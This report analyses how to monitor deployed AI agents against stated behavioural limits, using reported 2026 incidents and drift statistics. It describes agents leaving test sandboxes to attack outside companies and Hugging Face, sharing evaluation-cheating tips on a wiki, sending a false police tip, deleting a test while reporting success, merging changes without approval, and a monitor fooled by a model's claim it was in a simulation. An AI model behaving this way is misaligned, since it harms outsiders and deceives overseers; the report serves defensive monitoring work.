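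A detector may also learn to recognize how the bad steps were planted. If one model inserts them all, they may share patterns of wording or position that real misbehavior lacks. Advani acknowledges this risk of circularity and tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. These results make it less likely that the detector merely recognizes GPT-5's style. But neither collection includes normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

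In a large evaluation of intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the American defense research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the systems hadn't seen before, while false-alarm rates stayed about the same. Axelsson suspected that false-alarm rates held steady because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so they hadn't tested how the detectors handled unfamiliar innocent behavior. Agent detectors trained and tested on tidy, scripted runs could have the same weakness, and their false-alarm rates with real customers may be higher than those in the table.

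A better test would use the agent's own misbehavior. The shop could give its agent a few hundred refund requests for 180 euros with an approver who takes hours to reply, and keep the trajectories in which the agent splits the payment. For comparison, it should add tasks in which a customer returned two items at 90 euros each. The tool calls in the two groups would be nearly identical, so a detector that can tell them apart must be using something other than how unusual the sequence looks. The test would still cover only the temptations that someone at the shop had thought of.

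## Whether envelopes have caught misaligned agents

The real cases of 2026 are better evidence than tests with planted anomalies, which can't show whether a detector would catch an agent that misbehaves on its own. Most of these cases come from AI developers' own tests and internal use. In the best-documented ones, the developer expected its agents to stay off the internet, but they went online, and the developer took weeks or months to find out or to act.

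For each case, it helps to ask whether anyone stated an expectation beforehand, whether the agent visibly broke it, what raised the alarm and how long discovery took. A deployer would also want to know how many false alarms came with each correct one. That is harder to find out, because developers often report how their monitors perform on transcripts of an incident but not on ordinary ones.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

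Searches of old transcripts uncovered the four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. Before that, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. If a collection contains six bad runs, a 10% sample has only a 47% chance of including any of them.

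Anthropic began a full review on July 23, 2026, because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Its first report dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months before the review. A fourth incident, which happened in January, came to light in August.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of those runs count as one incident because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in each. The search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access.

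Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or one in 52, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. In a second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprise seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts, and one in 69 million of all those searched, belonged to an incident.

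The rest of the 9.2 million transcripts should not be called false alarms, because the first stage searched for internet access, and many agents go online for good reasons. Some of the flagged transcripts may also contain milder misbehavior, since the search was for cases about as bad as the known ones. The first stage passed its results to a model, which saved people a great deal of work. At one minute per transcript, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review all 9.2 million.

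The false alarms that matter most are the transcripts Claude wrongly passed on to people. If it did this with 1% of the transcripts it read, people had 92,000 false alarms to check, and if it did this with 0.01%, they had 920. Anthropic's totals don't include the number of these false alarms, so nobody can calculate the search's precision from them.

The search was also a small test of recall, and it found all four known incidents. A method that finds each incident with a probability of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result supports a recall of at least 47% with 95% confidence. It supports a lower figure if the staff designed the search with those incidents in mind.

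### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. None of these monitors had been running during the evaluations.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
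| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model mentioned the harm |

The cyber classifiers would have ended every run, since one flagged turn is enough. But they flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, so they can't distinguish an assigned attack from an unassigned one.

Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that checks each proposed action before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue. If each action has an independent probability p of being blocked, the average number of actions before this happens is:

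(1 − p³) / [p³ × (1 − p)]

That comes to about 7 actions at Mythos 5's rate, 11 at Opus 4.7's and 3,100 at the research model's. The blocks probably cluster around the harmful steps, so the last figure may be much too high. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and got blocked again. The research model rarely continued after a block, but few of its actions would have been blocked. Anthropic suspects that this is because the model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block.

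These percentages describe auto mode's performance on three bad runs. They don't measure how often it blocks legitimate work, so a deployer can't use them to predict how many of its alarms will be right.

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact, including the agent's written reasoning. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

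Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would probably have made it miss the research model's incident, so it isn't a general solution. The tool calls in that incident didn't reveal that anyone had been harmed, and the monitor reacted only when the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. A deployer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and accept an alarm from either, though this would cause more false alarms. The deployer could also give the monitor a written scope with a rule that the agent's opinion about whether something is real doesn't change what is allowed. Nobody has tested that on these transcripts.

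In response to these incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, but that is weaker evidence than if Anthropic had built it beforehand.

### How much warning a network limit would have given

All four evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, so the matching limit is that the agent connects to no machine outside the exercise. A program can check this from the network's records without reading the agent's reasoning or judging its motives. False alarms should be rare, because an agent in a closed exercise has no legitimate reason to connect to an outside machine.

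Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and began publishing its package around action 1,395. Opus 4.7 found the outside company at action 1,816, attacked it almost immediately and started downloading its users' email addresses at action 1,841. The runs had about 1,900 and 2,100 actions respectively, and each took between 10 and 34 hours. If the models worked at a steady pace, an alarm at the first outside connection would have come 7 to 25 hours before Mythos 5 began publishing the package, but only 7 to 25 minutes before Opus 4.7 began downloading the addresses.

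A person could have stopped Mythos 5 in time, but stopping Opus 4.7 would have required either a very quick person or software that cut the connection automatically. Exceeding the limit therefore has to trigger an immediate response, not just add a line to a report read the next morning.

The check also has to be separate from the network's settings, or the same misconfiguration can disable both.

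### Alarms that OpenAI did not act on

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that an alarm is not enough. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

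OpenAI had expected these agents to work alone and offline, and had set up their environments accordingly. But the agents exchanged messages through an internal software service and reached the internet. Both breaches can be seen without judging the agents' motives. Some of the agents recognized the problem, and a few wrote that they would not take part.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
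| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | OpenAI did not act on the warning |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
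| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents |
| July 19–20 | A security alert reported unusual activity with credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the runs and made the connection |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert and reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. About six weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the break-in. An alert about unusual behavior finally led to the discovery, so looking for anomalies worked in this case, but only more than a week after the damage began.

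OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it had not turned them on for these evaluations. It later found that the current version of the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behavior, so the July version may have done worse. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the current version would have raised on other evaluations.

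The company also ran the same evaluation under the conditions its customers use. With ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for ordinary deployers, but it also means that a test without those instructions can greatly overstate the danger in use, and that a deployer who removes them should test again.

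Impossible tasks made the problem worse here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A deployer could treat long work without success as a warning sign and review those trajectories first, without needing to know the agent's intentions.

OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual default, in which work continues until somebody proves there is a problem. The rule would have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face, which took place over days, but it would have been too slow for Opus 4.7, which took 7 to 25 minutes.

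In a second case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had turned an old German wiki for software developers into a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in their evaluations. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Almost any limit on the number of posts would have flagged this activity. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not say when it had learned of it. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore knows whether its monitors caught the posts.

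### What OpenAI's monitoring totals show

Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own coding agents analyzed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, which requires human review, and none triggered the most severe kind. Many of the 1,000 came from people deliberately testing the system.

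That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, then at most 0.005% of trajectories (one in 20,000) raised a moderate false alarm, which is below the 0.009% at which half of the shop's alarms would be right. A strong model reading whole trajectories can therefore keep false alarms below that threshold.

The totals don't show how much misbehavior the system missed. Neither does the low false-alarm rate, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an even lower one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the share of misbehavior its monitor misses in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. The absence of top-severity alerts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected a top-severity case.

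OpenAI has since added more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which probes first monitor the model's internal activity, then a model reviews the trajectory, an agent investigates further, and a human responds. The company evaluates the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The audits are especially useful because they can reveal misbehavior that did not trigger an alarm.

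A shop that rents an OpenAI model may get some of this monitoring, depending on how its software connects. According to OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring*, the system covers one of the company's interfaces but not another, older one. It can stop a conversation only if the software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. Because the system runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before it raises an alarm, so the shop could learn of a bad refund after the money has gone.

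According to the page, a flag also means only that the agent's actions need review. It doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions. The deployer may not get a reason for the alert, so staff then have to compare the agent's actions with the intended work, which is much easier if somebody has written that work down.

### Anthropic's less serious cases

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four kinds of conduct to the earlier record of break-ins: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

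*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that during a test, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The article also reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them.

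The count of "four incidents in 481 million transcripts" includes only severe incidents, so a lower threshold would give a higher count. A list of permitted tools would have allowed the police tip, because browsing agents ordinarily fill in forms and sending the tip didn't require breaking into anything.

A slightly more specific limit would have stopped it, such as letting agents in tests read real websites but not submit anything to them. Anthropic chose a stricter limit and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

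### A test that allowed internet access

A ban on internet access can't be used when the task requires the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Allowing internet access was standard practice for the institute's cyber tests at the time, but that has since changed.

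Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Anthropic later built simulated exercises that recreated behavior from the UK test and from its own incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of those runs. In about three-quarters of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but treated everyone it dealt with as a bot or an actor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation and caused severe harm less often. A rule that applies only when the agent believes its target is real would therefore give little protection.

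An envelope for the UK exercise would have needed to limit what the model did online. A limit on writing is more practical than a list of permitted websites. The agent may read anything, but it may create accounts, post messages or submit code only on sites named in its task. With a list of permitted websites, an agent researching a problem may have good reason to read hundreds of pages, and each one on an unlisted site would be a deviation.

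The same limit would have flagged the package Mythos 5 published, the posts on the German wiki, the police tip and the visa forms. It would also have covered a case OpenAI described in July, in which a model uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub despite restrictions meant to block outside access. Nobody would have needed to predict the particular misbehavior in any of these cases. The shop's rule that emails go only to the customer concerned or to staff is already such a limit.

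### Misbehavior through permitted actions

A limit on writing to outsiders doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving within its assigned work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for this kind of misbehavior in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and the research organization Transluce's own work. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success.

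In one session, the user wanted the agent to update a set of tests. The agent could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and reported that the conversion was complete. A coding agent is allowed to delete tests and has to report on its work, so both actions were of a permitted kind. The fault was deleting the test without mentioning it in the report.

Other cases in the same data are easier to catch. Some agents merged changes into a program's main version without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the changes. An automated check can compare each merge with the record of approvals, as the shop's contract does for refunds above 100 euros.

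The shop's agent could do something similar to deleting the test. Suppose it emails the staff to ask them to approve a 140-euro refund and says the coffee machine is back in the warehouse, but the order record shows no parcel. The agent has used a permitted tool to write to a permitted person at the right moment. If the staff believe the email and approve the refund, the payment also satisfies the formula for large refunds. To catch the false statement, the shop has to check the email against the order record.

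*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further cases, including models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabeled material. If an agent's job is to write code or assign labels, its list of permitted actions has to include that work, so a check for harm has to examine the code or labels themselves. These case studies show what models can do, but they don't measure how often it happens in use.

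Deception makes such checks harder, and it is common among the known cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 (57%) involve both overreach and deception. A grader that relies on the agent's own account would do badly on those. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because it doesn't count uneventful tasks and omits agents that successfully concealed their actions.

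### How common misbehavior was

The searches found very different rates. The last column gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, calculated the same way as for the shop.

| Records | Misbehavior counted | Rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search | Severe incidents | 1 in 69 million | 0.00013% |
| Anthropic's first search | Severe incidents in cyber evaluations | 1 in 23,500 | 0.4% |
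| Zhang's coding sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | About 1 in 50 | 65% |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders | 1 in 5 | 96% |

The rates vary because the searches counted different things in different settings. Break-ins are much rarer than false reports, and a model in a hacking exercise with its safeguards off has more opportunity to do harm than one answering questions about parcels. A deployer therefore can't take a base rate from any of these rows. But the table suggests that low precision is mainly a problem when searching for rare, serious misbehavior, and that a detector for more common, milder misbehavior can be right most of the time.

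If severe cases of misrepresented success were as common in OpenAI's 20 million trajectories as in the coding data, at 2%, about 400,000 trajectories would contain one. OpenAI's system raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts. The agents, the users and the definitions of "severe" all differ, and OpenAI may not treat an exaggerated report as worth an alert. Even so, the low number of alerts isn't good evidence that this kind of misbehavior is rare.

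### Two readings of the record

One reading is that simple limits stated in advance would have exposed the worst cases. The other is that the hard cases involve agents that use permitted actions for the wrong purposes, or monitors that accept the agent's excuses. Several cases support both readings.

| Case | Evidence for simple limits | Evidence that they are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four evaluations | Every model connected to machines outside the exercise | One monitor accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation |
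| Hugging Face | The agents went online and exchanged messages, contrary to the setup | OpenAI saw signs of this in May and did not stop it |
| German wiki | The agents wrote thousands of posts on an outside site | None |
| Anthropic's October cases | Some agents got past access restrictions | Submitting a form is a normal browser action |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | The model's actions affected people outside the exercise | The task allowed internet access |
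| Zhang's coding sessions | Some agents merged changes without authorization | Others deleted a test or exaggerated their success |
| Lynch and colleagues' case studies | None | The harm was in the content of the work |

The first reading fits the break-ins well. In each, the agent broke a limit that a program could have checked, usually before the worst damage. The Mythos 5 run is the clearest example. The offline monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would probably have missed it, but a check on connections would have raised an alarm at action 30, whatever the model believed. The Hugging Face incident shows that a named person also has to be responsible for stopping the work when the alarm comes.

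This evidence is retrospective. Nobody ran the same evaluations with and without a written envelope, and it is easy to propose the right limit once the incident is known. This objection applies more to the limit on writing to outside sites, which was drawn from the cases themselves, than to the network limit, because the developers had already decided that the agents should be offline.

The second reading probably deserves more weight than the number of known cases suggests. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But a deleted test or a misleading email to a colleague may never be noticed. Zhang found cases like these by searching ordinary sessions in which nobody had reported an incident.

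Which reading matters more also depends on the agent. A research model with a command line and an open network can go many places it shouldn't, so limits on where it goes will catch a lot. The shop's agent has three tools and can do little outside its job. Most of the harm it could do would come from refunds it shouldn't pay, false statements and changes requested by the wrong person. Setting a cap on the total refunded per order would take an afternoon, but the shop will have to keep comparing what the agent tells customers and staff with the records.

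## How an envelope goes out of date

An envelope that is accurate when the agent goes live can become wrong later, even if nobody edits it. This drift is separate from mistakes in the original envelope. Bhardwaj's drift score tracks change within a single session, but the changes that make an envelope out of date usually take days or months.

An envelope can go out of date because an indicative statement in it, such as the 60/25/12/3 mix, becomes false. An optative statement, such as the 100-euro refund limit, can't become false, but the shop may stop wanting it. If prices rise until the staff are approving 300 routine refunds a day, the shop needs to change the limit even though the agent obeys it.

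There are four main causes of drift.

| What changes | Example at the shop | What it affects first |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask for | More customers want to redirect parcels | The mix of tasks |
| The model | The vendor retires the current version | The forecast of misbehavior, and the usual steps and quantities |
| Instructions or tools around the same model | Someone adds "keep replies short" to the prompt | The same, but with no new model to alert the shop |
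| The outside world | The courier starts marking parcels as received at pick-up | The facts that the rules rely on |

Song considers such changes a bigger problem for companies than the randomness of language models. Most start outside the team that runs the agent, and the team often learns of a change only when something goes wrong.

### Users ask for different things

New products, world events, newly connected tools and the seasons change what people ask an AI system to do. Williams and colleagues tested how well old requests predict current misbehavior by repeating their deployment simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

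Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. If the true rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24.

Age is only one possible reason for the difference. WildChat users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. A recent dataset with the same features might also have produced worse forecasts than OpenAI's own traffic.

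Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found the largest errors where use had changed the most. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. But they also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, including these six. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors probably explain the higher one.

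Old requests still contain useful information. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shop that builds its first profile from old customer emails can likewise expect them to be a fair guide to common questions, but a poor guide to anything customers started asking for only after the agent arrived.

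### The model is replaced

The table gives the observed rates for four successive OpenAI models, in cases per 100,000 replies, and shows how much a forecast can change with a new version.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11 | 38 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 32 | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35 | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69 | 53 | 89 | 110 |
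| Unsafe help with self-harm | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled within about seven months. A deployer therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better in every respect, or that a trend will continue. Some of the variation may come from differences between users, because each model was in use during a different period. A deployer also has to change models when its current one is retired, at a time somebody else chooses.

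### Instructions change around the same model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
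| March 26 to April 10 | The software was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tool |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's employees.

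Anthropic had also tested the instruction about length for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. It had released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing results from before and after the release would have mixed the two effects. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which suggests that the prompt caused it.

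A drop in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77% is easy to miss, because a team needs about 3,400 independent test tasks on each version to distinguish it clearly from chance. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number.

These were quality problems, and Anthropic doesn't report that they made the agent break rules. Still, a written range of ordinary quantities might have helped find the bug, because an agent that forgets what it has done probably makes more tool calls per task. The shop's average number of look-ups would rise, even if every task stayed under the limit of five.

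### The outside world changes

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of the EU AI Act's rules, all of which had been due to apply by August 2, 2027. An agent that advises companies on the Act using instructions written that spring would now give some wrong dates, even though its model, its instructions and its customers' questions have not changed.

Another company's software can also be part of the outside world. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients afterwards and uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds, which are tighter for high-risk patients. The first system's vendor then retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. "High risk" now describes a slightly different group, so the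 second system's thresholds may no longer suit its patients. The second system may perform worse because of an improvement to a product that its own vendor doesn't control.

### Variation within one deployment

An envelope may need checking even when the model has not changed. To see whether misbehavior is stable between releases, Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within one deployment with the change from one model to the next. The median variation across categories was larger within a deployment than between successive models, but for the categories that varied most, the change of model made the bigger difference.

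OpenAI updated its instructions to the models and made other adjustments during the deployments, so the weekly variation doesn't come from users alone. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its time in use.

Chance probably contributes as well. The sample for GPT-5.2 has about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. Misbehavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero the following week. Chance matters much less for more common misbehavior, such as concealing uncertainty, which appears about 65 times a week.

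Taken at face value, the results support forecasting from the most recent traffic. They also suggest that a deployer who checks only at model releases will catch many of the largest changes but miss much of the ordinary change between releases.

### How quickly drift becomes visible

A shift in what customers ask for can be obvious within a day. Suppose account changes rise from 3% to 5% of the shop's 10,000 daily tasks. At the old share, the shop expects 300 a day, with a standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of:

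√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

The new count is 500, which is 200 more than expected, or about 12 standard errors. With daily checks, chance alone would produce an excess of three standard errors or more only about once every two years.

Real days vary more than this formula assumes, because Mondays differ from Sundays and a late lorry can prompt hundreds of related messages. If such events typically move the count by 50, the combined standard error is about 53, and the rise is still almost four times that. A smaller shop with 100 tasks a day would need about a week for the same shift to reach three standard errors.

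A change in the rate of rare misbehavior takes much longer to detect. Suppose the rate of misaligned tasks doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the shop has a perfect detector. At 10,000 tasks a day, it expects n cases over n days at the old rate and 2n at the new one. The standard error at the old rate is √n, so the increase of n cases equals √n standard errors. That is only 2.6 standard errors after a week and 3 after nine days.

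Nine days is also optimistic, because the count at the new rate varies and will fall short of the threshold about half the time. To have a 90% chance of noticing the change, with a 1% risk of a false alert, the shop needs about three weeks.

An imperfect detector makes the wait far longer if nobody reads its alarms. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the doubling raises alarms from about 100.9 to 101.8 a day, and that rise would take about three years to reach three standard errors. If staff read every alarm and count only the correct ones, the rise reaches three standard errors in about ten days.

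When the shop knows that a change is coming, it can run 5,000 large refunds through the old and new versions of the agent before switching. If the old version splits 0.4% of them and the new version splits 0.8%, the number of split refunds rises from about 20 to about 40, a difference of 2.6 standard errors. The same doubling would take weeks to see in live traffic. But the test only works for changes that somebody tells the shop about and for misbehavior it knows to look for.

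### Version numbers, expiry dates and triggers

Version numbers let staff find out what changed and undo it. Song recommends a release manifest, which lists the exact versions of the contract, prompt, model, tools and graders that a company deploys together. Each task's record then points to the manifest in force at the time. If split refunds increase in May, staff can see what changed since April and restore April's whole combination.

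In this scheme, the contract gets a new version only when the required behavior changes. If the team is forced to move to a new model, the contract stays the same, but the team needs a new manifest and has to rerun the tests. Buonincontri proposes a similar link between an approved statement of purpose and exact model and tool versions.

Zhao adds that the grader needs its own version number. If refund failures rise from 1% to 1.5% after the shop adopts a stricter grader, the shop should run both graders on the same saved trajectories before concluding that the agent got worse.

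An expiry date is most useful for facts that nobody monitors. The shop's software tracks the mix of tasks every day, but it can't detect when "received" no longer means a parcel is in the warehouse. The shop could have that definition expire every three months and renew it only after someone has checked 50 records against the shelves. Even if all 50 are correct, the 3/n rule implies that up to 6% of all records could be wrong, so the check would catch a new courier habit but could miss occasional mistakes.

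Zhao recommends that every reliability claim include a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment. Listing these changes also lets evaluators redo only the part of the assessment that a change affects.

| Trigger | What the shop should redo |
|---|---|
| New model | The replay, the contract tests, and the usual steps and quantities |
| New instruction or tool | The contract tests, and the replay for the tasks it affects |
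| Account changes reach 6.5% of tasks | The overall failure rate, using the new mix |
| New courier or returns policy | The rules that depend on it, with approval from their owner |
| New grader | The measured failure rates, using saved trajectories |

The 6.5% figure comes from the failure rates. Each percentage point that moves from order-status questions to account changes adds about 0.049 percentage points to the total. Starting at 0.43%, the total reaches the shop's tolerance of 0.6% when account changes make up about 6.5% of tasks. The rise to 5% would add only about ten failures a day and bring the total to 0.53%, which is within that tolerance. But the rise was unmistakable, so a trigger based on statistical significance would have led to an unnecessary meeting.

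After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic began running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed that product's system prompt. It also introduced waiting periods and gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable. These steps take time, but without them in March and April, users were left to find the faults.

### Relearning the envelope automatically

Software can remove much of this work by recalculating what is normal from the last few weeks of activity. This keeps the envelope close to current use and prevents many alarms each December. But misbehavior that grows slowly can become part of what the software counts as normal.

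Suppose the agent splits one refund a day without approval, and the number grows by 5% a week. The software raises an alarm if a week's total is more than 50% above the average of the previous four weeks. Ignoring random variation, each week is only about 13% above that average, so the alarm never sounds. After a year, the agent is splitting nearly 13 refunds a day. If the shop had kept the first week as a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded in the tenth week.

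Some parts of an envelope are safer to relearn than others. The software can update the mix of requests fairly freely because customers write the requests, but the agent can still affect the mix. If it promises refunds that it never pays, more customers will write to ask where their money is, and software that relearns the mix would treat these complaints as ordinary order-status questions. The software should never relearn permissions, because frequent rule-breaking is not a reason to allow it.

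For agents that improve themselves, Song forbids an optimizer from changing the criteria used to score it. Under a similar rule for relearning, the software could propose a new baseline, but a person would have to approve it. The shop should also keep a fixed set of trajectories that must always raise an alarm, including the two 90-euro refunds, and test each proposed baseline on them. Song's test sets are similar in that every failure found in use becomes a permanent test case, and nobody may drop a case just because a new version fails it.

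### Two legal models for planned changes

Regulators have a similar problem with products that manufacturers keep updating after approval. American and European rules both let a company declare some changes in advance.

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, which issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed modifications without a new submission for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk,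 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research covering 2023 to 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It makes an exception for changes to systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider determined those changes beforehand and the initial assessment covered them.

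| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI-enabled medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
| Advance declaration | Specific modifications, with methods and an impact assessment | Changes foreseen in the conformity assessment |
| Declared change | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Undeclared change | May need a new submission | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |
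| Timing | Final guidance since December 2024 | High-risk requirements apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

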